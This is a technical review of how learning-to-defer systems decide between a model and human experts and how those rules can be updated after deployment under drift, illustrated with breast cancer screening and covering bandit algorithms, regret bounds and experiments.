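# Updating learning-to-defer policies after deployment

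## What a deferral rule compares, and what can change after deployment

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning in which a system decides, case by case, whether a model or a human expert answers. It grew out of older work on classifiers that may decline to answer, but also accounts for who takes the case next and how often that person is right. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the example of content moderation, where an algorithm filters out the obvious violations and human moderators look at the rest. The deferral rule is the function that decides who answers. Developers fit it to past data, but once it is in use, the cases, the model or the experts can drift away from that data. The methods discussed here update the rule while it is in use. Their common baseline is the frozen rule, which stays as it was at deployment.

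Breast cancer screening is a convenient example. Many programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, most images show no sign of cancer, and radiologists are scarce, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes of screening programmes generally. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) proposed decision referral, in which the algorithm settles the exams it scores with high certainty and a radiologist reads the rest. The algorithm would then clear some women with no human reading, which current evidence does not support. The systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* supports AI as a second reader and as a way to cut workload, but finds no adequate evidence for replacing the radiologist. The screening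 model and single radiologist used below are therefore a simplification.

### The ideal rule

Suppose that every wrong answer costs 1, whoever gives it, and that asking the radiologist costs a further c in the same units. The input x is a mammogram. If the model answers with the likeliest class, the expected cost is one minus the probability of that class. If the radiologist answers, it is one minus the radiologist's chance of being right on such an image, plus c. The system should defer when the radiologist is the cheaper option, which comes to this:

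P(expert correct | x) − c > highest class probability, max P(y | x)

Mozannar and Sontag proved the rule for experts who cost nothing to consult. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) extended it to a positive cost c, with a larger model as the expert. Suppose a mammogram is 93% likely to be normal, and a radiologist reads such images correctly 97% of the time. If c is 0.02, the radiologist's side is 0.97 − 0.02 = 0.95, which is above the model's 0.93, so the case should go to the radiologist. If c is 0.05, the radiologist's side falls to 0.92 and the model should keep the case. Jitkrittum and colleagues also show that misrouting a case increases the expected loss by exactly the difference between the two sides, which is 0.02 in the first situation and 0.01 in the second, so mistakes close to the boundary do little harm.

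The expert's term averages over everything the radiologist may know and the system does not, such as a symptom the woman reported, so an expert can beat even the best possible model of x. Counting all errors equally suits screening poorly. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) studied five UK screening services, where 1.7% of the women turned out to have cancer within the follow-up period. A reader who called everyone healthy would therefore have been right 98% of the time. Mozannar and Sontag's general formulation can penalize a missed cancer more than a false alarm. The rule then keeps the same structure but compares expected losses instead of probabilities.

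### How developers train the rule

Developers don't know the true probabilities, so they estimate them. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) distinguishes single-stage methods, which train the predictor and the deferral function together, from two-stage methods, which keep the predictor fixed and train only the deferral function.

For joint training, Mozannar and Sontag give the classifier one extra output, "defer". Each training example consists of the input, the true label and the expert's answer. The loss always pushes up the output for the true class, and also pushes up the "defer" output when the expert was right. If q is the expert's chance of being right on x, the loss is at its minimum when each class y has output P(y | x)/(1 + q) and "defer" has output q/(1 + q). The denominators are the same, so picking the largest output reproduces the ideal rule with c = 0. Trained networks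 only approximate that minimum. According to *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022), this form of the loss tends in practice to overestimate the expert's chance of being right, which is a reason to check the estimate before relying on it.

Jitkrittum and colleagues train a separate deferral rule and leave the model unchanged. On held-out cases, they record 1 if only the expert was right, −1 if only the model was right, and 0 otherwise. A small network learns to predict this number from the model's output probabilities, and the system defers when the prediction exceeds c. Training doesn't use c, so an operator can change it later without retraining. The network has only two hidden layers, of 64 and 16 units, but it still overfitted badly in one of their experiments, so refitting a rule on a few weeks of recent cases could carry the same risk.

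Both approaches need records of the expert's answers on cases where the truth is known, because nothing else in the data can be used to estimate P(expert correct | x). These records are easiest to collect before deployment, because afterwards the radiologist reads only the cases the rule defers.

### What can change

| Change | In the screening example | What it disturbs in the rule |
|---|---|---|
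| Class priors (label shift) | Cancer becomes more common among the women who attend | The model's class probabilities, and usually the expert's accuracy |
| Inputs (covariate shift) | A clinic buys new mammography machines | The estimates for unfamiliar images; the true probabilities at a given x stay put |
| Relation of input to label | The programme redefines which lesions count as disease | Both probabilities |
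| Expert's accuracy (expert drift) | The radiologist tires, or gains experience | The expert's term |
| Expert availability | The radiologist is away or has a backlog | The cost c, or the option of deferring at all |

A class prior is the frequency of a class among arriving cases. Under label shift, only the class priors change, while cancers and healthy breasts look the same as before. Bayes' theorem then gives the correction to the model's probabilities. If the share of women with cancer rises from 1% to 2%, the odds of cancer roughly double for every image, so a mammogram that the frozen model still scores at 10% should get about 18%.

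The radiologist's performance can also change. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) gave radiologists 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, without disclosing the proportion. In ordinary screening, the original readers of these images had caught 61% of the cancers and cleared 98% of the healthy women. The study's readers caught 81% and cleared 67%, and correct decisions over the whole set fell from 80% to 74%. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the readers gradually realised how common cancer was in the set and unintentionally lowered their threshold for suspecting it. The original readers also had biopsy histories and reported symptoms, so prevalence may not explain all of the difference. A deferral rule that keeps the easy normal cases likewise gives the radiologist a list with a higher proportion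 of cancers, although the rule is based on records of radiologists reading ordinary lists. Using the rule may therefore make its expert term inaccurate from the first day.

Covariate shift does not change the ideal decision for any particular image, but the model's estimates get worse on images unlike those it was trained on. Kelly and colleagues found that Google's mammography model flagged 10.9% of women for recall on a newer type of Hologic machine and 6.3% on an older one, though the two groups of women may also have differed.

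A change in the relation between input and label is harder to handle. Label shift also changes P(y | x), but only by a factor that depends on the class, which makes it tractable. A change in what the label means can't be reduced to such a factor. The model and the expert are both scored against that label, so the change affects the accuracy of both, and measuring the effect requires new labels.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) models expert drift by adding a time index to the expert's term and leaving the model's side unchanged. Its example is a radiologist whose accuracy falls over a long shift and perhaps recovers after lunch, a premise that fatigue studies support. Experts can also drift more slowly. Kelly and colleagues report that human readers' specificity rose between 2016 and 2023, especially at one service.

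Experts' availability depends on who is present and how busy they are. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) lets the set of experts on duty differ from one case to the next, and the rule may choose only among those present. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026), the cost of deferring a case includes the extra waiting it imposes on later cases, and becomes infinite when the queue is full. Whether a mammogram should go to a radiologist or stay with the model can therefore depend on how long the radiologist's queue is.

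### A wrong threshold and a wrong ranking

The ideal rule ranks cases by the expert's chance of being right minus the model's, and defers those for which this difference exceeds c. After a change, the ranking may still be sound but the threshold misplaced, which moving the threshold can fix. The ranking itself may also be wrong, in which case no threshold separates the cases the radiologist should have from the ones the model should keep.

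Suppose the radiologist's accuracy drops by 3 percentage points on every image. Every score in the frozen rule is then 0.03 too high, and raising the threshold by 0.03 restores the ideal rule exactly. If accuracy instead drops by 10 points only on dense breasts, those cases need to move below other cases in the ranking, and changing the threshold cannot reorder them.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) shows this for classifiers that abstain rather than defer to an expert. If a correction to the confidence scores preserves their order, the model keeps the same cases at any given rate of answering, and makes the same errors on them. The paper's experiments on the image dataset CIFAR-100 support this. Temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a single constant, improved calibration (the agreement between stated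 probabilities and observed frequencies) but left the distance from a perfect ordering largely unchanged. With many classes, it can reorder cases slightly. Averaging five separately trained networks does change the order, and it reduced that distance the most.

Kelly and colleagues report what looks like a threshold failure in practice. They set their model's threshold on data from around 2016 and ran it silently at two London services in 2023 and 2024. The model flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, where the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Its ranking seemed intact, because the area under the curve, which is the chance that a breast with cancer scores higher than one without, was 0.98 in both the old and new data. After about two weeks the team reset the threshold, and the model's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, against 4.7% for the human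 readers at both services. The team's target was at most two percentage points above the first reader, which the model met at the first service but not the second. The new data included only 73 cancers. The threshold was also for recalling women and involved no deferral, so the ranking is by likelihood of cancer and doesn't show whether the model or a human reads a given image better. Kelly and colleagues expect that resetting thresholds can correct for moderate drift, and that large changes in imaging may require retraining.

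Whether a change in class priors counts as a threshold failure depends on what the rule sorts by. Doubling the odds of cancer for every image preserves their order by probability of cancer but can change their order by confidence. Suppose the model gives one image a 10% probability of cancer and classifies it as healthy with 90% confidence, and gives another an 88% probability and classifies it as cancer with 88% confidence. After the correction, the confidences are about 82% and 94%, so the second image now ranks above the first.

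Ranking can also fail because the rule ignores the expert. Jitkrittum and colleagues paired a general image classifier with an expert model trained mainly on dogs. A rule that used only the general model's confidence deferred unfamiliar images of all kinds, including many that the dog specialist was worse at classifying. A rule that also used the specialist's confidence did clearly better. When the expert was as broad as the general model, the two rules performed similarly.

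### What the system finds out afterwards

The available feedback determines which repairs are possible. Full labels include the correct answer and the expert's answer for every case, as in the training data, but deployed systems rarely have them.

Under chosen-action feedback, the system receives feedback only on the action it took. In the protocol of Dang and colleagues, if the model answers, the system observes whether the answer was right. If the system defers, it observes whether the expert was right and what the consultation cost. It does not observe how the other party would have done.

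Saketos and colleagues assume deferred-only feedback, in which a deferral returns the true label, after a delay if there is a queue, and an answer from the model returns nothing. They also assume that the experts are always right, but in practice somebody has to verify a radiologist's opinion before it can serve as a label. With deferred-only feedback, the system may overrate the model on some kind of case, stop deferring such cases, and so lose the labels that would have corrected the mistake.

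In the remaining regime, the system receives no feedback and sees only the inputs. Inputs alone can show that the images have changed and, under the label-shift assumption, how the class frequencies have changed, but not whether the radiologist has got worse at reading them.

Screening passes through several of these regimes over time. A recall leads to further tests, which establish fairly soon whether the woman has cancer. If the model clears a woman, nobody learns whether that was right until a cancer appears or she returns for her next screening, which in the UK is three years later. Kelly and colleagues allowed 39 months of follow-up for their retrospective labels. When they reset the threshold two weeks into the live trial, they had recall rates but no outcomes.

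### Measures of quality

Coverage is the share of cases the model answers itself, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. If the model answers 700 of 1,000 mammograms and gets 14 wrong, coverage is 70% and selective risk is 2%. Neither number includes the radiologist's errors on the other 300. A rule can lower its selective risk by deferring more cases, even if the radiologist does worse on them than the model would, so both numbers need to be reported with the error rate or cost of the whole system.

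Regret is the total extra loss over a run compared with a stated reference policy. If it grows more slowly than the number of cases, the extra loss per case shrinks towards zero. For example, a regret of 100 after 10,000 cases is 0.01 per case, and a regret of 1,000 after a million is 0.001. Dang and colleagues use the best fixed strategy in hindsight as the reference, whereas Saketos and colleagues use the optimal policy for the model's true accuracies, subject to the same queue. The choice matters because a method can have low regret against the best fixed strategy and still perform badly if conditions have changed so much that every fixed strategy does badly.

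The share of loss recovered puts different updating methods on one scale. It is (adapted − frozen) divided by (best achievable − frozen), with all three figures on the same quality measure. Suppose a screening system is right on 96% of cases until new machines arrive, when the frozen rule's accuracy falls to 90%. If the best achievable rule for the new machines would reach 95% and an adapted rule reaches 93%, the share recovered is 3/5, or 60%. The calculation leaves out the original 96% because that accuracy may no longer be achievable. If the adaptation had lowered accuracy to 89%, the share would be −20%, and the operators would have done better to keep the frozen rule. The measure becomes erratic when there is little to recover. With a frozen rule at 94.8% and a best achievable 95%, a random change of 0.2 points in the adapted rule's measured accuracy can move the share from 0% to 100%.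 The measure also requires an estimate of the best achievable figure, which normally takes labels from after the change, so a laboratory can report it much more easily than a hospital can.

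## Theory: learning when only the chosen action is scored

Researchers call learning from chosen-action feedback a contextual bandit problem, after a gambler who sees the payout only of the slot machine being played. The context is the information the system has about a case before it chooses. A system that always takes the action with the best record so far can keep taking it after another action has become better, because it collects no evidence about the alternatives. The system therefore has to try other actions occasionally, and in deferral each trial is a decision about a real case.

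The bandit algorithm of Dang and colleagues starts with no knowledge and learns to classify and to route at the same time.

### One case, step by step

Suppose a screening service has three radiologists. The system then has five possible actions: label the image "healthy", label it "cancer", or send it to radiologist A, B or C. The algorithm keeps a set of weights for each action, and an action's score is the weighted sum of the image's features plus a constant. For each arriving case it goes through these steps:

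1. It drops the actions of radiologists who are off duty. From the weights of each remaining action it subtracts the average over those actions, so that the available scores add up to zero. The algorithm repeats this projection whenever the set of radiologists changes. All available scores shift by the same amount, so the highest stays the highest.
2. With probability 1 − γ it takes the action with the highest score. With probability γ, the exploration rate, it draws one of the available actions at random, each equally likely.
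3. It observes the outcome of that action and of no other.
4. From this one outcome it estimates the training loss for the case, dividing by the probability with which it had chosen the action.
5. It moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the estimated loss. If the weights as a whole have outgrown a preset size B, it scales them back.

With full labels, the training loss would resemble Mozannar and Sontag's, with one term for the true class and one for each expert. Each expert's term is weighted by one minus the cost of using that expert, where costs range from 0 to 1. In the usual set-up, an expert who errs costs 1, so their term has zero weight, while an expert who is right costs only the fee for consulting them.

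Chosen-action feedback reveals at most one of these terms. If the chosen label is wrong, or the chosen radiologist errs, the estimated loss is zero and the weights don't change. So the algorithm learns only from successes, and an action that keeps failing falls behind because other actions' successes lower its score. This wastes some information. With two classes, a wrong "healthy" label means cancer, but the algorithm uses that inference only when no expert is on duty.

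### Why divide by the probability?

The division in step 4 is called importance weighting. Suppose radiologist B is not the current favourite but would earn a credit of 0.9 on a certain kind of image. At an exploration rate of 10% with five actions, the system picks B on 2% of these images. Each time it does, it enters 0.9/0.02 = 45 instead of 0.9, and on the other 98% it enters 0. The average is 0.02 × 45 = 0.9, which is B's true credit. Without the division, the average would be 0.018, and B would look useless because the system seldom picks B. The probability of picking an action cancels in this way whenever it is above zero, so the estimate is unbiased. The method fails when the probability is exactly zero, because the system then never observes a credit for that action.

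The drawback is high variance. The estimate is 45 with probability 0.02 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.02 × 45² − 0.9², or about 40. Its standard deviation is about 6.3, seven times the quantity it estimates. The system needs about 4,000 such images to bring the standard error of the average down to 0.1. In the proof by Dang and colleagues, the upper bound on the expected squared size of a gradient step is N³ρ²/γ, where N is the number of classes plus experts, ρ bounds the length of the input vector, and γ is the exploration rate. Halving the exploration rate doubles this bound.

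Exploring less avoids some bad decisions but makes learning noisier. Suppose the exploration rate falls as t^(−a), where t is the case number. A random action adds at most 1 to the loss, so exploration adds roughly T^(1−a) over T cases. Gradient descent has a regret of about √T times the typical gradient size, which grows as T^(a/2), so its regret is about T^((1+a)/2). The two terms grow equally fast when a = 1/3, and both are then of order T^(2/3).

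### The regret bounds and their assumptions

With an exploration rate of t^(−1/3), capped at one half, the expected regret is

O((B N^(3/2) ρ + 1) T^(2/3)).

The O notation omits a constant, so the formula describes how the bound on regret grows but doesn't predict a number of errors. With ten times as many cases, the bound is 4.6 times as large, and the bound per case falls by slightly more than half. This bound comes from the revised paper. Dang and colleagues' abstract in the conference proceedings gives N·T^(2/3), which grows more slowly with the number of actions, N. Doubling N doubles the older bound but multiplies the revised one by 2.8, or by 5.7 if the permitted weight size B must grow in proportion to N.

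The bound requires three assumptions. First, the scores are linear in the features. Second, excess training loss carries over to excess real loss at a fixed rate, which holds for the loss used here if the class of rules is rich enough. Third, the minimizability gap is zero. This gap is the difference between the training loss of the best single rule for the whole run and the loss attainable by picking the best rule separately for each case, so it is zero only if one rule is best on every case.

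That last assumption is strong. According to the paper's analysis, the ideal score is K − 1 for the best of K available actions and −1 for every other action. With five actions, a single linear function would have to output exactly 4 or −1 on every image. A linear function of continuous measurements such as breast density will not normally do that. If the gap is positive, the bound gains an extra term that can grow in proportion to the number of cases.

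Dang and colleagues also prove a better rate, O(B N^(3/2) ρ √T + B² N³ ρ²), under a "concentrated-score" condition. Each class gets a score equal to its probability, and each expert gets a score equal to the expected credit. On every case, the best action's score must be at least 1 − 1/√T of the total, which is 99% for 10,000 cases. They call this a theoretical low-noise regime and do not claim that it holds in their experiments. The bound is correct, but it doesn't apply to a system that has reason to defer. The class probabilities add up to 1 and an expert's score can't exceed 1, so an expert's share of the total is never more than half. The condition can therefore hold only where one class is nearly certain and every expert on duty has an expected credit near zero.

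### Low regret and drift

Regret here is measured against the best fixed rule in hindsight. Suppose 10,000 cases arrive and consultations are free. Radiologist A is right on 95% of the first 5,000 cases and 75% of the rest, radiologist B is right on 75% and then 95%, and the model is right on 88% throughout. The images don't indicate which radiologist is better on which cases. Always using A, or always using B, gives 85% accuracy, so the best fixed rule is to leave every case to the model. A learner that does so has zero regret and makes 1,200 errors, while a rule that switched from A to B after the first 5,000 cases would make 500. If the frozen rule sends every case to A, as would have seemed right at deployment, the zero-regret learner recovers (88 − 85)/(95 − 85), or 30%, of the accuracy lost by not switching.

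Low regret therefore does not prove that a method tracks drift. The zero-gap assumption also fails in this example, so the theorem does not guarantee even the 88%. Dang and colleagues allow time as an input, and a linear rule that uses it could switch from A to B once but could not switch back after lunch.

They considered stronger reference policies. No algorithm can succeed against an unrestricted one, which may be any sequence of rules, because if labels are coin tosses, some sequence gets every label right by luck. A policy with a separate rule for each combination of experts on duty would be a meaningful reference, but with ten experts it would need 1,024 rules.

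The algorithm's step size also shrinks as t^(−2/3), which helps it converge but slows its response to later changes. Steps at case 1,000,000 are a hundred times smaller than those at case 1,000. If a radiologist's accuracy drops late in the run, the algorithm will keep sending them unsuitable cases for much longer than if it had dropped early.

### The price of random actions

If the action for case t is random with probability t^(−1/3), that probability is 10% at case 1,000 and 1% at case 1,000,000. About 15,000 of the first million actions are random, or 1.5%, which would hardly matter for sorting news articles.

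In the screening example, two of the five actions are class labels, so about 6,000 of the 15,000 random actions would be diagnoses made without regard to the image. About 3,000 women would hear that they are healthy and another 3,000 that they have cancer. At the 1.7% cancer rate in the UK services that Kelly and colleagues studied, about 50 of the women in the "healthy" group would have the disease. A screening programme is very unlikely to accept this. The algorithm also needs the outcome of each case before the next one arrives, but it may take three years to learn the outcome for a woman who was cleared.

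An obvious fix is to explore only by deferring. The 6,000 random labels would produce 3,000 errors, because each image has two possible labels and only one is right. If a radiologist who is right 97% of the time read the same women's images instead, there would be 180 errors. Counting each reading as 0.02 errors adds 120, for a total of 300, a tenth as much. *Online Decision Mediation* uses this kind of exploration. It treats the expert as an oracle, so deferring removes the risk of error, incurs an immediate penalty, and reveals the expert's decision as a new training example.

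The guarantee above would no longer hold after the change, because importance weighting cannot estimate the value of labels that the system has zero probability of trying. However, a system that already has a trained model can do without random labels if the model scores every deferred image in the background. Once the true label is established, the system can grade both the model's answer and the radiologist's, though it then depends on feedback from deferred cases only. It can also use fewer readings by exploring mainly where the two sides of the deferral rule are close, because misrouting a case there does little harm.

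### Experiments on news articles and images

Dang and colleagues tested the algorithm on 100,000 news articles from Reuters4, a dataset with four topics and 47,236 features. Each of the three simulated experts was at first always right on two topics and guessed on the other two, with average accuracies of 62%, 61% and 50%. In the hardest of three settings, the experts' availability varied at random, and their specialities gradually moved to other topics during the run. The loss stayed stable, overall accuracy rose, and the experts had high accuracy on the articles the algorithm sent them. The baseline picked an available action at random.

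This is better evidence of tracking than the theorem provides, because the specialities moved and the experts still received suitable articles. But the classifier was also learning throughout, and the results do not separate its improvement from that of the routing. The comparison also lacks a frozen rule, so we cannot calculate the share of loss recovered. The tested version differed from the one in the proof. It used AdaGrad, which adapts the step size for each weight, and an exploration rate of 10/√t, again capped at one half. This rate gives about 6,100 random actions, nearly twice as many as the theorem's schedule would.

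The other real dataset was CIFAR-10H, which adds human labels to small photographs of ten classes of object. The team added random noise to the images the model saw and sorted the human labels into three "experts", each reliable on four of the ten classes and about 44% accurate overall. The experts and their availability stayed fixed. The baseline let the model answer when its confidence was at least 0.5 and otherwise picked an expert at random.

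| | Learned rule | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.2% | 61.5% |
| Mean loss (errors plus 0.05 per consultation) | 0.395 | 0.413 |
| Share of cases deferred | 95% | 55% |
| Accuracy of the three experts when consulted | 73%, 80%, 58% | 42%, 35%, 43% |

The learned rule was clearly better at choosing among experts, but it is doubtful that it was good at deciding when to defer, because it deferred nearly everything. The reported averages imply that the model was right on roughly one in seven of the few images it kept, not far above the one in ten expected from random labels. Most of those images were probably kept for exploration. Under the baseline, the model was right on about 88% of the images it kept, and the learned rule sent many such images to people who were right about 68% of the time. With these same decisions, the baseline would have had the lower loss if the consultation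 fee had been above about 0.095 of an error instead of 0.05, although the algorithm might have learned to defer less at that fee. The theory for linear scores did not apply, because the classifier was a deep network.

### Exploring by confidence, within a budget

A system can also explore through optimism instead of random draws. *Online Decision Deferral under Budget Constraints* (Reid, Sühr and colleagues, 2024) considers a system with a fixed, already trained model, one human, and a total budget for consultations. After a short random warm-up, the system computes the highest performance still compatible with the data for each option and chooses the option with the higher figure. Suppose the estimate is 94% plus or minus 4 points for the radiologist and 96% plus or minus 1 point for the model. The optimistic figures are 98% and 97%, so the system defers. After more readings, the radiologist's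 margin may shrink to 2 points, which lowers the optimistic figure to 96%, and the model keeps such cases from then on. The system thus explores only where uncertainty could change the decision, and it always uses either the model's answer or the human's, never a random label.

The system enforces the budget by putting a price on each consultation. This price works like the cost c in the ideal rule, except that the system raises it whenever spending runs ahead of an even pace and lowers it when spending falls behind. When the budget is nearly gone, the model takes all remaining cases.

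The regret, again measured against the best static policy, is of order d√T × (OPT/B + 1), ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features, B is now the budget, and OPT is the static policy's total reward. The proof assumes that each option's expected performance is a fixed function, such as the logistic curve, of a weighted sum of the features. It also requires a budget above √d × T^(3/4). If we ignore constants, a problem with 20 features needs a budget large enough to consult on 45% of 10,000 cases, or 14% of a million, at the maximum price per consultation. Reid and colleagues say that their approach can readapt after a shift, but leave continuous adaptation to future work.

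The method was tested on records of 396 people who each solved ten knapsack puzzles, which ask for the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. A simple greedy procedure served as the model. It did about as well as the participants on average, but it did well on different puzzles. With an unlimited budget, the learned routing did better than either the humans or the procedure alone. Regret grew roughly as t^(2/3), faster than the √t in the theory. One likely reason is that some puzzles give noisier results than others, which the theory excludes. With half or a quarter of the budget, regret was substantially higher, since fewer consultations also meant less data about the humans.

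A second test used 28,997 image classifications by 145 people, with the time each person took as the cost. The method did significantly worse with the smallest budget and the weaker of two models. Many participants took much longer than the median, and the system predicted these times poorly, which reduced its performance when the budget was small. In all the main experiments, the system received feedback on how well the model would have done even when it deferred. Chosen-action feedback doesn't include this information, so the results are probably better than they would be under that feedback alone.

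*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) objects to bandit formulations in general. A consultation has a cost now and a benefit later, when the label improves the rule, and it is unclear how to express both as a single reward. The paper also considers the best policy in hindsight an ill-defined benchmark for its purpose, which is to train a good rule from few expert answers. The objection seems right for that purpose. For a system that keeps running, the reward problem has less force because regret also counts the later decisions that a consultation improves, but the benchmark problem still applies.

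### Correcting the expert's answer

All these methods use the expert's answer unchanged. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) lets the system correct the answer first, for numerical predictions scored by squared error. Suppose the outcome is +0.3 or −0.3 with equal chance, the model always predicts 0, and the expert's answer is always 0.3 too high. Both have a squared error of 0.09, so an ordinary deferral rule will never consult the expert if there is a fee. Subtracting 0.3 makes the expert's answer exactly right, so consulting the expert is worth any fee below 0.09.

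The system has to learn the correction while deciding whether to buy, which is difficult because early corrections are poor and make a useful expert look too expensive. If the system then stops asking, it never gets the data to finish the correction. The algorithm, Response-Aware UCB (upper confidence bound), includes a limit on the total error from unfinished corrections. It gives less weight to purchases where its risk estimates are most uncertain, and adds a bonus for experts whose corrected error could still prove low.

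Its regret is of order √T log(T+1) for fixed problem parameters. The reference policy picks the best expert and correction separately for each case, but the proof assumes that the ideal corrections and the resulting risks depend on the features through parameters that never change. An expert's bias may vary with the temperature if temperature is a feature, but not for reasons outside the features. The system also sees the true outcome after every case, whether or not it consulted an expert, as happens in weather forecasting but not in cancer screening.

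Montreuil and colleagues compared the algorithm with seven bandit methods that leave answers unchanged, on one synthetic stream and three based on weather data. The algorithm had the lowest sum of squared error and fees on all four. On weather data from Jena the sum was 3.73, 7% below the best alternative's 4.02, and on the other streams it was 2–3% lower. As the fee rose to fifty times its base level, the share of cases on which the system bought an answer fell from 96% to 0.1%, and the algorithm's advantage nearly disappeared. Most of the gain seems to come from the corrections themselves, because a standard bandit method given the same corrections did equally well on three of the four streams.

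Three of the seven alternatives were designed for changing conditions. The one that gradually discounts old data was narrowly the best of the seven on the Delhi weather stream, but not elsewhere. The two that restart learning when they detect a change came last on both the synthetic stream and Jena. A restart discards earlier observations of the experts, which are slow to replace under partial feedback.

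## Theory: learning when only deferred cases are labelled

When only deferred cases are labelled, there is no need to let the model answer randomly chosen cases, because each review also shows whether the model's prediction was right. However, the system learns nothing from the cases the model answers.

### The trap

Suppose the model is right on 60% of mammograms of a certain kind. A wrong answer has a loss of 1, a review has a loss of 0.25, and the radiologist is always right and reads the image at once. The average loss is 0.40 if the model answers and 0.25 if the system defers, so the system should defer every such case. With these losses, it should defer any kind of case on which the model's accuracy is below 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

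The system isn't given the model's 60% accuracy, so it starts by deferring and keeps a running average of how often the model was right. If the model is right on the first case, the average is 100%, and the system lets the model answer the next one. That case returns no label, so the average stays at 100% and the model answers every later case as well. Each of these cases adds 0.15 more loss on average than deferring would, or about 15,000 over 100,000 cases. In 60% of runs, this happens at the first review. Other runs stop deferring later, when the average reaches 75%, for instance after one error and three correct answers. In total, about 73% of runs permanently stop deferring. A frozen rule that always deferred these images would have avoided this extra loss.

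Only overestimates of the model's accuracy last, because a system that underestimates the model keeps deferring, and the reviews correct the estimate. If the model is right 95% of the time but errs on the first case, its average starts at 0% and the system keeps deferring. The reviews continue, and the average rises until it passes 75%.

Saketos and colleagues observed the trap in simulations with language models. On one combination of model and dataset, a rule based on plain averages had a regret of 11 in its best 100,000-case run and 10,658 in its worst. In all nine combinations they tried, runs with fewer deferrals tended to have more regret, with correlations between −0.85 and −0.95.

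### A pessimistic estimate of the model

Their algorithm, KL-PBD, replaces the average with a lower confidence bound, which is the lowest accuracy still plausible given the reviews so far. It sorts cases into K levels by the model's confidence and estimates the accuracy of each level separately. For a level with n completed reviews and an observed accuracy ĥ, the bound is the smallest q that satisfies

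n × kl(ĥ, q) ≤ log T + log log T

Here T is the planned number of cases. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, kl(ĥ, q) = ĥ log(ĥ/q) + (1 − ĥ) log((1 − ĥ)/(1 − q)), measures how badly a true accuracy of q fits an observed accuracy of ĥ. A level with no reviews has a bound of zero. The system defers while the bound is below the threshold.

At T = 100,000, the right-hand side is about 13.96. After n correct reviews in a row, ĥ is 1 and the bound is e^(−13.96/n). After a single lucky review, the bound is less than one in a million, while the plain average is 100%. The bound reaches 0.75 only after 49 correct reviews in a row, which a model that is right 60% of the time has about a 1 in 74 billion chance of producing. Longer sequences with some errors could also make the bound too high, but a concentration inequality in the paper's proof shows that, for a single level, the chance of the bound ever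 exceeding the true accuracy is below 0.1%.

Pessimism about the model is equivalent to optimism about deferring, so Reid and colleagues' budgeted method uses the same principle. This principle suits deferred-only feedback because it favours deferring, which produces labels.

The drawback is that some reviews are unnecessary when the model is good. The table gives rough figures for the same example, assuming the observed accuracy matches the true accuracy.

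| Model's true accuracy | Reviews before the model may answer | Extra cost of each review | Total extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97 | 0.20 | 19 |
| 90% | 193 | 0.15 | 29 |
| 80% | about 2,000 | 0.05 | 100 |
| 76% | about 52,000 | 0.01 | 520 |

The closer the accuracy is to the threshold, the more reviews the system needs to determine whether it is above or below. Each unnecessary review adds less regret, but total regret still rises. The first regret bound follows this pattern and is of order K log T / γ, where γ is the smallest nonzero distance between any level's accuracy and any threshold that the optimal policy uses. A second bound, of order √(KT) up to logarithmic factors, applies when accuracies are arbitrarily close to a threshold.

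Saketos and colleagues also prove lower bounds that match. Any algorithm that does well whatever the accuracies are must pay, for each level the model should answer, about

(accuracy − threshold) / kl(accuracy, threshold) × log T

in long runs, when an error costs 1. For the 95% case this comes to 16 at T = 100,000, not far below the 19 in the table. When reviews are immediate, KL-PBD attains this lower bound in the limit. Levels that belong with the expert add nothing to it, because even the optimal policy defers them and the labels come free. In the worst case, no algorithm can improve on √(KT) by more than logarithmic factors.

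### When deferred cases wait in a queue

In the full model, deferred cases join a queue with limited room, and every waiting case adds a holding cost in each round. This adds an expected future cost to each deferral, and the threshold becomes

1 − (review fee + added future cost) / cost of an error

The algorithm calculates the added future cost by working backwards from the last round. The threshold falls as the queue grows. In the paper's main experiments, an error costs 1, a review 0.25 and each round of waiting 0.03. The experts finish a case in 35% of rounds. With these values, the threshold is at most 0.69 instead of 0.75 even when the queue is empty, because a deferred case usually has to wait.

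Because of the queue, pessimism about the model can lead the algorithm to let the model answer a case that the optimal policy would defer. If the algorithm underestimates the model, it also overestimates how many future cases will need a review, and so how valuable a free place in the queue is. The proof shows that the changing estimates add only a logarithmic amount to the regret. Late labels add at most a fixed amount of regret per level, because the number of deferred cases still without a label can never exceed the queue's capacity.

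Two bandit algorithms that ignored the queue and counted only the fee for each deferral had 24 to 450 times the regret of the better version of KL-PBD in eight of the nine combinations. The exception had a model so accurate that the queue was almost always empty. In a separate test where the expert finished a case in only 20% of rounds, the queue under these algorithms was full 41% to 56% of the time. When the expert finished every case before the next one arrived, accounting for the queue made no difference.

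A policy with low regret can still leave many errors, because even the best policy does so when there are few reviewers. In a synthetic test, KL-PBD had a regret of 194 with a slow expert and 301 with one four times as fast, but 77% of answers were correct with the slow expert and 96% with the fast one.

### Experiments on mathematics and medical questions

Saketos and colleagues tested three small Qwen language models on 8,792 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, about 9,100 competition-style problems from NuminaMath, and 187,005 multiple-choice medical exam questions from MedMCQA. Each model answered every question 20 times. The system took the most common answer and used the share of the 20 answers that matched it as the confidence score, which gives 21 levels. The datasets' answer keys served as the expert's labels. The queue could hold eight cases, and each run used 100,000 randomly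 drawn questions.

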